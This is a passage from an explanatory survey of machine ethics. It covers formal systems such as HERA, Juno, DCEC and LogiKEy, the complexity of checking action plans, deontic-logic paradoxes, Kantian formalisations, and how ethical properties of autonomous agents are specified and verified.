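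Juno also makes goals easier to specify. The team found that users could not easily list the goals of each action, because this requires a strong grasp of the model's causal chains. Users instead name goals for the whole system, and a consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is one of these goals and the action is a but-for cause of it. This also makes it harder to excuse an action by adding a goal to it, since the goal would apply to the whole system and the action would have to bring it about.

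Dennis and colleagues compared a utilitarian Juno agent with a Kantian one in a smart home that can switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian agent does this whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent does it only for the presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television programme. The children enjoy the game in both cases, but the Kantian agent doesn't count this because their enjoyment isn't its goal.

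The Kantian rule can only exclude actions, and on a quiet evening it excludes none, so an agent that relied on it alone would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The team therefore had the Kantian agent use utilitarianism to choose among the actions the rule permits. They also used model checking to show that both agents try to evacuate the house if there is a fire.

### Judging whole plans

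HERA and Juno judge one action at a time, but a robot usually follows a plan with many steps. Judging each step separately can give the wrong result. For example, a utilitarian robot could never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended the approach to whole plans, and a journal version followed in 2020.

In this system, each action has conditions under which it is possible and effects on the state of the world. Events such as the movement of a trolley happen at fixed times. Each action and each fact has a utility, and the value of a plan depends on the facts that hold at its end.

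The table applies six principles to pulling the lever that diverts the trolley and to pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The last column gives the difficulty of checking a plan under each principle.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No other reachable outcome has a higher utility | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
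| Do no harm | Leaving out some or all of its actions would not avoid any of the final harms | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any of the final harms | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | None of the final harms is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets five conditions similar to HERA's | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

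Asimov's first law makes every option impermissible, including doing nothing, because someone dies whatever the agent does, and another plan could always have saved that person.

The verdict on pushing the man depends partly on how the modellers describe his death. They treat his being on the track and his being dead as a single fact, so his death counts as the means of stopping the trolley. If these were separate facts, only his being on the track would be the means, as with the man thrown off the boat. Pushing him would still violate the principle of double effect because the modellers also treat pushing as bad in itself.

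Because only the final state counts, a plan is allowed to injure someone if it heals the injury before the end. A modeller who objects can add a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

### Why checking a plan is hard

The but-for test is harder to apply when several steps can produce the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The person can still see it if either light is removed, so the test shows that light was necessary only when both are removed. But removing every instance can also fail. If a plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, whereas removing one changes it.

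A program may therefore have to test every combination of actions in a plan. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ combinations, so one with 30 actions has more than a billion. Testing combinations also detects harms that two of the agent's own actions would each have caused alone. It still misses harms that would have happened without the agent, such as the death of the man somebody else had already fatally poisoned.

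In the table, polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which computers can usually manage. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer can be proved by a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. Here, the counterexample would be a set of steps whose removal avoids a harm, and finding it may take exponentially long. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, and nobody knows a fast method for every case of a co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

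Judging a plan by utilitarianism is hard because the program has to determine what else the agent could have achieved. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues take any planning problem and add a trivial action worth 1 and a reward of 1 for solving the original problem. A plan consisting only of the trivial action is then permissible only if the original problem has no solution. A program that could always judge such a plan quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any planning problem has a solution.

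Deontology is easy to check because the modeller has already decided which actions are bad, and the program only has to look them up. If the program had to work out whether a statement was a lie or a promise was binding, the check could be much harder. An earlier analysis formalised the theories differently and found that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case, so the results depend on how the theories are formalised.

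They are also worst-case results. A robot that compares a few short plans may have no difficulty. For single actions, Dennis and colleagues show that Juno can build its HERA model in polynomial time. But a robot with long plans and many options may have to use an approximate judgment or a principle that is easier to check. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines tractability for human minds as well as machines.

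## Ethical reasoning by theorem proving

A theorem prover starts from general statements, whereas HERA evaluates a model of a single situation. People write moral rules and facts as axioms, and the prover derives what the machine must, may or must not do. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed a strict form of this approach, in which robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected.

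### What happens after someone breaks a rule

In the simplest deontic logic, called standard deontic logic, O(p) means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, O(¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden. Two axioms do most of the work:

K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))

D: ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p))

K lets a program pass from one obligation to another that it requires. D rules out conflicting obligations.

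This logic fails when someone has already broken a rule and a further rule applies for that case. Logicians call the further rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found an example in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. For one customer's data, it comes down to four statements:

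1. O(lawful): the company must process the data lawfully.
2. ¬lawful → O(erase): if it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. O(lawful → ¬erase): under its contract with the customer, it must keep data that it processes lawfully.
4. ¬lawful: it has processed the data unlawfully.

Statements 2 and 4 give O(erase), while 1 and 3 give O(¬erase) by axiom K. Axiom D does not allow both, so the statements are contradictory in this logic, even though they describe an ordinary breach and seem consistent. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover can derive that somebody ought to commit murder.

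Writing the contract as lawful → O(¬erase) would remove the contradiction but leave the contract with no content, because once the processing is unlawful, every statement that begins "if lawful" is automatically true.

Dyadic deontic logics avoid the problem by attaching a condition to each obligation. O(q/p) means that q is obligatory given p. Lennart Åqvist's system E, one such logic, orders possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. In the best worlds, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. In the best of the worlds where it has broken the law, it erases them. The two obligations don't conflict because they have different conditions.

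The program must still include the breach in its query to derive the duty to erase the data. If it queries what is obligatory in general, system E returns the obligation for the best worlds, which is to keep the data.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also use a conditional obligation operator in DCEC. O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that agent a ought, at time t, to bring about ψ if φ holds. Similar operators express what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends or perceives at a given time. They can be nested, so a formula can state that a robot believes that a nurse knows that a patient intends to leave.

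DCEC uses the event calculus, an established way of representing change in logic, for physical events. Events happen at particular moments and make facts true or false, and those facts stay that way until another event changes them. If a trolley is rolling along a track and nobody acts, the program can derive the trolley's position at any later moment.

Knowledge and belief need special operators because ordinary logic lets a prover replace one name for a thing with another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give the example of a detective who knows that the owner of a knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the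 premise that he does not.

The group's prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by hiding such statements from the part of the program that makes substitutions. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe its procedure:

1. Replace each statement about beliefs, obligations and so on with a single symbol that has no internal parts.
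2. Give the result to an ordinary theorem prover and stop if it finds a proof.
3. Otherwise, apply the special rules for belief and obligation to derive new statements.
4. Repeat until there is a proof or nothing new to derive.

One of the special rules turns an obligation into a goal. If the agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to bring about ψ if φ holds, then ψ becomes its goal:

B(a, φ), B(a, O(a, φ, ψ)) ⊢ G(a, ψ)

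The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left. The rule depends on what the agent believes, so a robot that mistakenly believes a patient has agreed to an injection may adopt the goal of giving it.

### Double effect on the trolley track

In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used DCEC to automate the principle of double effect. An action is permissible in their system if it meets four conditions:

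1. The program cannot derive that the action is forbidden.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also listed a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all. They left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what would be true in other circumstances.

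HERA tests whether a harm is a means to the good effect by setting the harm to false and recalculating. DCEC removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still occurs. In the tests, a trolley is heading for two people. If the agent diverts it onto a track where a third person stands, the two still survive when that person is removed, so the death is a side effect. If the agent instead pushes the third person in front of the trolley, nothing stops it when that person is removed, so the death is a means of saving the two.

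This test does not depend on whether the person's death and presence on the track are treated as separate facts, a choice that affected the verdict in Lindner's planning system. But it works badly when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. If a drug cures a patient and also causes nausea, removing every statement about the patient removes the cure, so the test would seem to count the nausea as the means of curing them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when two events share an object.

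They gave each death a utility of −1 and required a net benefit above 0.5, so an action that saved two people but resulted in one death met this requirement.

| | Divert the trolley | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| Statements describing the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check for a harmful means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
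| Verdict | Permissible | Not permissible |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to check prohibitions and intentions in both scenarios. Approving the decision to divert the trolley therefore took between two and three seconds, in a scene with three people and one vehicle. That is fast enough for planning a robot's daily tasks but too slow for a car to avoid an imminent collision.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the obligation to save the two people as an axiom, and the program derived the intention to save them from it. They would have preferred to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they wanted to match psychological experiments in which people are explicitly told to save the pair. Without the axiom, the program could not have derived an intention to save anyone, so even diverting the trolley would have failed the third condition.

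The 2019 paper describes a revised principle that also allows self-sacrifice. An agent may use a harm as a means if it knows the harm affects only itself.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to use the conditions to check other programs, including neural networks. This requires knowing what the other program intends and what it treats as forbidden. They imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it, which violates the principle. An observer could not tell the two cars apart by their behaviour. Asking the program about its intentions would help only if it reported them honestly, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider a completely opaque system impossible to verify this way.

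### Ethics in the operating system

Bringsjord's group wants ethical reasoning in the operating system because of conflicts like the one facing the robot that guards a prisoner of war. In a simplified version of the example, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe, the self-defence module contains the rule

attacked → O(retaliate)

and the module for managing detainees contains

O(¬harm_prisoner)

Each rule is consistent by itself, but the two lead to contradictory obligations once the prisoner attacks and the robot knows that retaliating would harm the prisoner. A designer who checks each module separately will miss the conflict. Detecting it requires a component with access to both modules and to what the robot knows about the world.

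Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, develop this argument with a healthcare robot. One module requires the robot to take care of a patient's needs, and another records that the patient needs money. The robot's stored knowledge includes the facts that it must have money before it can give any, that it cannot earn money legally, and that it could get some by selling drugs. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when checked separately, but a theorem prover given all the statements together finds the contradiction.

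They therefore want every robot's operating system to include an "ethical substrate" between all the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve every action and every new or updated module. They also argue that thieves could delete ethical software that runs above the operating system. Building it into the operating system would make this harder, though a sufficiently skilled thief could replace the whole system.

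Finding a contradiction does not determine which rule should be changed. The 2015 proposal is to reject the new module or make the smallest change that restores consistency. In the healthcare example, deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the duty to take care of the patient. The robot would need a ranking of its rules, like Ethan's, to choose which to keep.

The group's own robot software did not yet meet the requirement in 2015. It used its ethical component only when it classified a situation as ethically charged. It then ran quick, shallow checks, drew analogies with past cases, and used DCEC only if these did not settle the matter. A situation that the software failed to recognise as ethically charged would never reach the theorem prover.

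### LogiKEy: testing the logic as well as the theory

Users of DCEC have to accept its logic, whereas LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and his colleagues presented in 2019, lets its users change the logic and compare the results. LogiKEy's first layer contains deontic logics, the second contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and the third contains applications, such as a component that checks a robot's proposed actions.

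Writing a new theorem prover for every deontic logic would take a great deal of work. LogiKEy instead translates each logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that can make general statements about properties as well as things. Powerful provers for this language already exist. In the translation, a statement such as "lawful" becomes a function that is true or false in each possible world. System E's conditional obligation becomes

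O(q/p) := ∀w [(p(w) ∧ ∀v (p(v) → w ≽ v)) → q(w)]

where w ≽ v means that world w is at least as good as world v. The formula restates the definition above: q holds in every world that is among the best of those where p holds. The whole translation takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.

Isabelle has automatic provers, which search for a proof that a conclusion follows from the axioms. It also has model finders, which search for an imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true, or in which the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. Benzmüller and colleagues used both kinds of tool on the data protection example.

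| Question | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the statements be true together? | The model finder finds no such situation | The model finder finds one |
| Do they lead to a contradiction? | Yes, with a proof in a few milliseconds | The provers find none before they run out of time |
| Is it obligatory to kill a woman called Mary? | Yes | No, the model finder finds a counterexample |

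The situation that the model finder constructed shows that system E contains no contradiction. The provers' failure to find one would not by itself show this, because they might have needed more time.

The framework can also handle long philosophical arguments. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being they need to act, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant every other agent the same right. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller reconstructed the argument in Isabelle, which confirmed that the conclusion follows from their premises and helped them find and fix minor problems. Philosophers can still reject the premises, such as the axioms about goodness, obligation and interference used to get from needing freedom to having a right to it.

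These tools do not work for every logic. A student working with the group translated a logic of action and time that requires infinitely many possible worlds. Isabelle's model finders gave no useful answer because they search only for finite models.

### Two formalisations of Kant's universal law

The systems described so far receive their moral rules from people. Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative seems to offer a way to derive such rules, by asking whether everyone could act on the same maxim. (Lindner and Bentzen formalised the second formulation, about treating people merely as means.)

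Kant's readers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone acts on a bad maxim. Two researchers adopted the practical contradiction reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends. On this reading, a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone followed it. They chose it because another reading, on which the action itself becomes impossible, doesn't explain why killing is wrong. If everybody made false promises, promising would become impossible, but killing remains possible however many people do it.

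In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this test as an axiom to an existing dyadic deontic logic in Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. An agent s wills the maxim if C → A(s) holds in every world. The maxim is effective if G is achieved exactly when s wills the maxim. The axiom prohibits any maxim that would stop being effective if everyone willed it.

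Singh reports proofs of three verdicts, each of which needs further assumptions:

- **Lying is prohibited.** The liar's goal requires somebody to believe the lie, and Singh assumes that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it.
- **Joking is permissible.** The joker also says something false, but the goal does not require anyone to believe it.
- **Lying to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding is permissible.** Following Korsgaard, Singh assumes that the murderer conceals his purpose and so does not expect a lie. Korsgaard accepts that the argument does not cover a murderer who announces his plan.

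The results depend heavily on how someone describes the maxim. For example, a maxim of lying for money if one is named John Doe would pass the test, because few people have that name. Singh acknowledges the problem and leaves it to future work to determine which circumstances are morally relevant.

There also seems to be a mistake in the formula for a "well-formed" maxim. Singh found that the axiom led to contradictions unless it excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast. The printed formula requires, in every world,

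¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

But C → G is false only if C is true and G is false. The formula therefore requires that the goal is never achieved and the agent never performs the act. Nobody could will such a maxim, so "if everyone willed it, it would be ineffective" would be true of every well-formed maxim, and the axiom would prohibit them all. If the program uses this formula, it could prove that joking is permissible only from contradictory premises. The printed proof is consistent with this, since it cites neither the universal-law axiom nor the assumption about trust. A weaker formula, requiring only that the circumstances do not guarantee the act or the goal in every world, would match Singh's explanation, but someone would have to check the proofs again.

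Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a different system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Its maxims contain only an act and a purpose. Olson leaves out the circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. The test has three steps:

1. The agent wills a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way.
2. The agent wills to act on the maxim in that world.
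3. If these two commitments lead to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible.

In Olson's main example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan because she wants money to travel. To universalise this maxim, the system replaces the names with variables. Karli becomes "every agent" and Jan becomes "some agent":

∀x [Wills(x, has_money(x)) → ∃y Does(x, false_promise(y))]

The proof uses three background facts: someone else also wants money to travel, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. In the imagined world, false promises are common, so nobody believes Karli and her promise gets her no money. But acting on her maxim commits her to the view that the promise will get her money, which contradicts this result.

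Olson proves two more results in the same way. Karli may not murder a rival for a job, because in the imagined world someone would murder her for it too. She also may not gain leisure by never helping others, because in that world nobody would help her, and she could not stay alive without help. The difference between the proofs matches Kant's distinction between strict duties, such as not murdering, and looser ones, such as helping some people some of the time.

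Singh ran the proofs in Isabelle, whereas Olson writes them out on paper. None of Olson's background facts is a moral rule, which supports the claim that the system needs less built-in morality than most. But some of these facts are much too strong. If the program's description of the world included a single false promise, they would imply that nobody believes any promise and that no promise brings in money. Karli then could not even make an honest promise to repay Jan. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most".

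The result here also depends on the description of the act. Olson points out that the murder might pass the test if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgment.

### How far the proofs can be trusted

Dennis and Slavkovik think it may still be necessary to verify some "sanity" properties of systems like DCEC, even where the reasoning process makes the conclusions correct.

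Sound rules of inference never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but a program can apply them incorrectly. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still had to prove that their algorithm for ShadowProver was sound and complete, meaning that it derives only valid conclusions and can derive all of them. Benzmüller and colleagues have proved on paper that their translation of system E is faithful to the original, but they warn that such proofs do not guarantee bug-free software.

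Sound inference does not protect against bad axioms either. The prover validly derived an obligation to kill Mary from contradictory axioms. Model finders are good at catching such contradictions, but they cannot catch a rule that is consistent and wrong. For example, a theory that required companies to sell their customers' data could be consistent.

The prover also assumes that the facts it is given are true. In the trolley simulations, the program had a complete description of the scene, in which a body on the track was certain to stop the trolley. The 2017 system could not represent doubt about this. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a way to add uncertainty to this family of logics.

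First-order and higher-order logic are undecidable, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of axioms. Designers therefore have to decide what a robot does if it needs to act before its prover has finished.

Under the 2006 proposal, a robot performs an action only if it has a proof that the action is permissible. This rule is sensible for firing a weapon but not for pulling someone out of the water. The 2017 conditions for double effect carry the opposite risk. An action passes the first condition if the program fails to derive a prohibition, so a forbidden action could pass if the prover stops too early. Olson's test has the same weakness because it permits a maxim when no contradiction follows from it.

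Designers can avoid undecidability by using a simpler language. The basic form of System E is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem, given enough time. But this form cannot express general statements about all people or comparisons between the utilities of different outcomes, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that double effect requires both.

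## Deciding what should be proved

Someone has to write the requirement before a theorem prover or a model checker can be used to verify an explicit ethical reasoner. The obvious requirement, that the machine always does the right thing, can be turned into a specification only by saying what the right thing is.

*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains why it is difficult to decide what should be proved. People disagree about many versions of the trolley problem, and small changes in presentation can greatly change their judgments. If engineers cannot state the correct output for one input, they can hardly state a property that covers every input. A proof needs a definite target, but Dennis and Fisher thought in their 2018 paper that, without an agreed moral framework, a machine that weighs ethical features could at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

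### Letting stakeholders approve the rules

Designers can avoid deciding which morality is correct by asking the stakeholders, the people whom the machine will serve or affect, which values matter to them and in what order. In a top-down system, designers write the answers into the program as explicit rules or utilities, which stakeholders can examine and approve. If the reasoning procedure is also sound, the machine seems to be "correct by construction" and to need no further verification. Dennis raised this challenge by asking "So what is there to prove?" in the 2023 talk *Verifiable Machine Ethics*.

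The reply is partly convincing, because a family can tell a care robot that privacy matters more to them than convenience without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true. But Dennis and Fisher argue that people may approve rules without foreseeing their consequences. Their evidence is the smart home that would not evacuate during a fire at night. Each utility looked reasonable by itself, and the problem appeared only when the program applied the principle of double effect. The team that missed it included two of HERA's designers, so ordinary residents could easily have missed it too.

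One example is enough to refute the claim that approval guarantees correctness, though it cannot show how often approval fails. Designers could improve the process by showing stakeholders the resulting decisions as well as the rules. Someone would still have to check what the rules lead to, however, so approving the rules alone is not enough.

### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher identify two kinds of property that engineers can state formally without first resolving every dilemma. One concerns the implementation of the ethical theory, and the other the machine's choices in specified scenarios.

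An implementation property requires the program to apply its chosen theory correctly. If the theory ranks options, this usually means that the program always chooses the least bad one. For Ethan, the property is that whenever the agent selects a plan, no available plan is more ethical under its policy. One way to write this in temporal logic, for every pair of plans p and q, is

□((selects(p) ∧ available(q)) → ¬(q ≻ p))

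The symbol □ means "at every moment of every run", and q ≻ p means the policy ranks q as more ethical than p. A plan is available if the agent knows of it and can still try it.

A scenario property states what the machine should do in a particular situation. In the emergency landing example, the aircraft should land in the field with people only if the empty road is unavailable:

□(lands(crowded_field) → ¬available(road))

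The implementation property refers to the policy's own ranking, so it can hold for any ranking, whereas the scenario property does not mention the ranking and can therefore expose a bad one. Suppose a designer accidentally swaps people and property in Ethan's policy. If the empty field were unavailable, the aircraft would land among people even if the road were free. It would satisfy the implementation property, because the policy now treats harm to people as the lesser violation, but it would fail the scenario property. The smart home had the same kind of fault, since its refusal to evacuate followed correctly from the principle and the model it was given.

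Conversely, a program with stored answers for the four landing sites could satisfy every scenario property without applying an ethical policy, but it would have no basis for a decision at a fifth site.

Dennis and Fisher relate implementation properties to verification and scenario properties to validation. For example, when they checked the robot that follows Asimov's laws, they verified that it respected the order of the laws but did not validate whether stakeholders wanted that order. The match is not exact, because a model checker can also prove a scenario property. Validation then consists of choosing a suitable scenario and the right answer to it.

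In her 2023 talk, Dennis listed a third group of properties, which were sanity checks on overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. The 2024 paper does not list these separately, but a general scenario can serve a similar purpose. For example, a scenario can require that a smart home try to evacuate in any fire, by day or night.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, give a medical example of rules that pass verification but fail validation. They use a somewhat different kind of verification, which looks for structural errors in the rules. In their example, adapted from a MedEthEx dilemma, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is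 medium, and tries again immediately if the risk is high.

Dyoub and Lisi checked these rules for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy, and reported finding none. They then compared the rules with a "validation referent", a model of the correct decisions that domain experts help to build. The referent included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the robot's rules left out. Under those rules, the robot would accept a refusal whenever the estimated risk was low, even if missing the medicine would have serious consequences later. The structural checks could not reveal this because the rules were complete and consistent for the factors they covered.

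### Choosing scenarios and answers

A scenario tests only the parts of a policy that affect its outcome. None of the four landing sites involves harm to animals, so Ethan's policy could rank animals above people or below property without changing any of the aircraft's choices. Some scenarios would not reveal even the swap of people and property. For example, the aircraft would still avoid the road whenever the empty field was available, because landing in the field violates nothing under either ranking.

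Dennis describes three ways in which her group varied the aircraft examples:

- They left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated concerns.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

These methods cover many combinations that a person would be unlikely to test by hand. But they combine only items the engineers have listed, so they cannot detect that a road marked as empty runs past a school.

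Engineers can also derive scenarios from the rules themselves. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does this for rules on consent and the use of people's financial data. The project used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 first confirmed that the rules were consistent. The researchers then wrote a scenario that violated each ethical property, such as collecting data without valid consent, and Z3 found every scenario incompatible with the rules. A further test confirmed that the rules allow data collection when all the requirements are met.

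Such tests can catch mistakes in the formulas. But they can't show whether a rule is good, because a scenario that breaks the rule will conflict with it either way. To find that out, engineers need scenarios and answers from another source.

Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies could set general ethical requirements with help from experts, designers could add stricter codes of their own, and users could add personal preferences. These groups may need different forms of specification. Charisi and colleagues mention formal rules, example scenarios, and statistical limits on behaviour across a large set of test cases.

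By 2017 regulators had set few precise requirements. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, listed issues to consider but did not prescribe ethical requirements. Germany's transport ministry had announced more specific plans, under which driverless cars would have to accept damage to property to avoid injuring people and could not classify people by characteristics such as age or size. Engineers could express the ban on classification as a scenario property that requires the car to make the same choice when only a pedestrian's age changes.

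Other questions depend more on whose wishes count. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, where people's answers depended on who owned the robot. Dennis lists how to identify the stakeholders as one of the field's open questions. A hospital, a patient and the patient's family could each approve a different answer to the same scenario.

Verification does not require an answer to every dilemma. The agreed cases from which Anderson and Anderson derive their principles would make good scenarios and avoid some of this conflict. Engineers could leave disputed cases out of the scenario properties and still prove that the machine follows its policy in those cases. This would make the machine more predictable, but people who reject the policy would have little reason to be reassured.

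The expected answers can also contain mistakes. After Dyoub and Lisi added the missing rules to their care robot, they tested how strongly the model supported its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the referent, one case needed support of more than 0.70 for trying again later. They calculated 0.64 and concluded that the model still contained errors. But the revised model has the same certainty values as the referent, so the expert's own rules also seem to fail the test, and the required value may be wrong rather than the model. Dyoub and Lisi also seem to have left out the last rule's certainty value of 0.8. Including it would reduce the result to about 0.51.

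They suggest that referents could come from non-experts, domain experts or legal standards, and note that each source has limitations. They leave constructing the referents to future work.

### When the rules change after deployment

Consulting people more carefully before deployment cannot settle what a machine should do if its rules later change. For example, the designers of Juno considered systems in which users write some of the rules for particular contexts while the system is running. Dennis and colleagues therefore wanted to check that every context remains consistent with the key values of those users and other stakeholders.

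Dennis and Fisher consider a machine that gradually learns how its users rank their values. They suggest that it could store what it learns as explicit rules or rankings, then re-verify itself against standard scenarios while in use. If the users' preferences seemed to conflict with standard ethics, the machine would raise an alert. Dennis and Fisher sketch this idea but do not implement it.

A care robot might start ranking privacy above safety after a resident repeatedly complains about it entering the bathroom. If the standard scenarios include a fall in the bathroom, the check would detect that the robot would now stay outside.

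Dennis and Fisher do not say who would receive the alert or whether the robot could use the new ranking in the meantime. If the resident could dismiss the alert, it would give little protection to anyone else affected by the resident's preferences. If the resident could not dismiss it, the people who wrote the standard scenarios would have the final say over what happens in the home. Some residents may sincerely prefer privacy even after someone has explained the danger.

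The proposal also requires the machine to store its new rules in a form that engineers can check. Charisi and colleagues warn that formal verification and testing are likely to have limits when a machine learns new ethical principles, and that formal verification needs a symbolic representation of what the machine has learned. Even if engineers can check the rules, a change could cause harm in a situation that none of the standard scenarios covers.

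*Formal Raising* (2026) builds on earlier work such as Ethan's and applies ethical verification throughout a system's development, a process it calls raising. Frequent checks could catch a harmful change earlier, but developers would still have to decide which ethical properties to check.

### Four researchers on automating ethics

In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), Nallur, Dennis and two colleagues with different approaches discuss how far machines can take over ethical reasoning. They give their separate positions, then explain where they agree.

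Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are the most confident. Their method is to choose an ethical theory and a more specific code based on it, automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, build this reasoning into the operating system, and install the result in a machine. Each action is then the conclusion of a formal proof or argument, which a checker can verify by comparing every inference with the permitted rules.

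Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine a freight yard whose robots follow the principle of double effect. One robot diverts a runaway train so that it destroys one robot instead of five. They think governments could require transport companies to use such systems, and that the only obstacles are money and talent. But they acknowledge that the main ethical theories contradict one another, a problem for which they have no developed solution.

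Vivek Nallur, of University College Dublin, objects to choosing a theory first because several principles may apply to a real problem. He proposes giving the machine several ways of reasoning and, when they disagree, having it use the principle the immediate stakeholders prefer for that case. His example is a robot with a camera and screen that lets relatives or caregivers visit an elderly patient remotely. A caregiver may need to see the patient in the bedroom, where the patient expects privacy. Nallur also wants machines to be able to break a rule for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do.

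Nallur's approach takes more account of the people affected, but Dennis and Fisher's objection to stakeholder approval still applies. If residents had preferred double effect for their smart home, it would still not have evacuated them. Nallur accepts that any method of choosing between conflicting values could lead to mistakes, and that there may never be a deterministic way to choose between principles.

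Dennis thinks the choice of method is partly an engineering decision. Some machines may need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every action, while others may need only a governor, and machine learning may sometimes be enough. She argues that in every case someone must assess the claim that the machine reasons ethically. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's systems need this assessment too, because people can make mistakes when they describe the possible actions and their consequences. Dennis also wants better benchmarks, since the existing ones are small, ad hoc collections of examples.

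Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that artificial moral agents already exist, and present this as a theorem. Dennis and Nallur disagree. They accept that the theorem follows from the chosen definitions, but doubt that these definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent.

Nallur and colleagues agree that people can formalise and implement ethical reasoning adequate for many applications, and that most current applications with ethical impact should use this approach. They also consider it essential at present to validate these systems by testing them, consulting stakeholders and monitoring them after deployment, because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies to a real situation.

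Bringsjord and Govindarajulu look forward to a time when only formally verified AI systems are allowed to take ethically significant actions. If Dennis is right about mistakes in the descriptions and rules that people supply, those systems will still need validation.

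## Checking every case: model checking of ethical agents

Once engineers have written down a property, they must show that the program satisfies it in every case, including those they did not test. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have used model checking to do this for Ethan and Juno, as well as for the consequence engine and the robot that follows Asimov's laws.

Researchers model-check only the part of the machine that makes the decisions. An autonomous aircraft or robot usually has a hybrid design, in which continuous controllers handle tasks such as steering and balance while a BDI agent makes the high-level choices. In their 2013 paper on Ethan, Dennis and colleagues point out that certification authorities already know these controllers well because ordinary machines contain the same kinds. The agent is the new part, and it can be small enough for a computer to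 check exhaustively.

### How the search works

The method has five steps:

1. Separate the agent from the sensors and controllers around it.
2. List everything the agent can learn from them, as statements that are either true or false.
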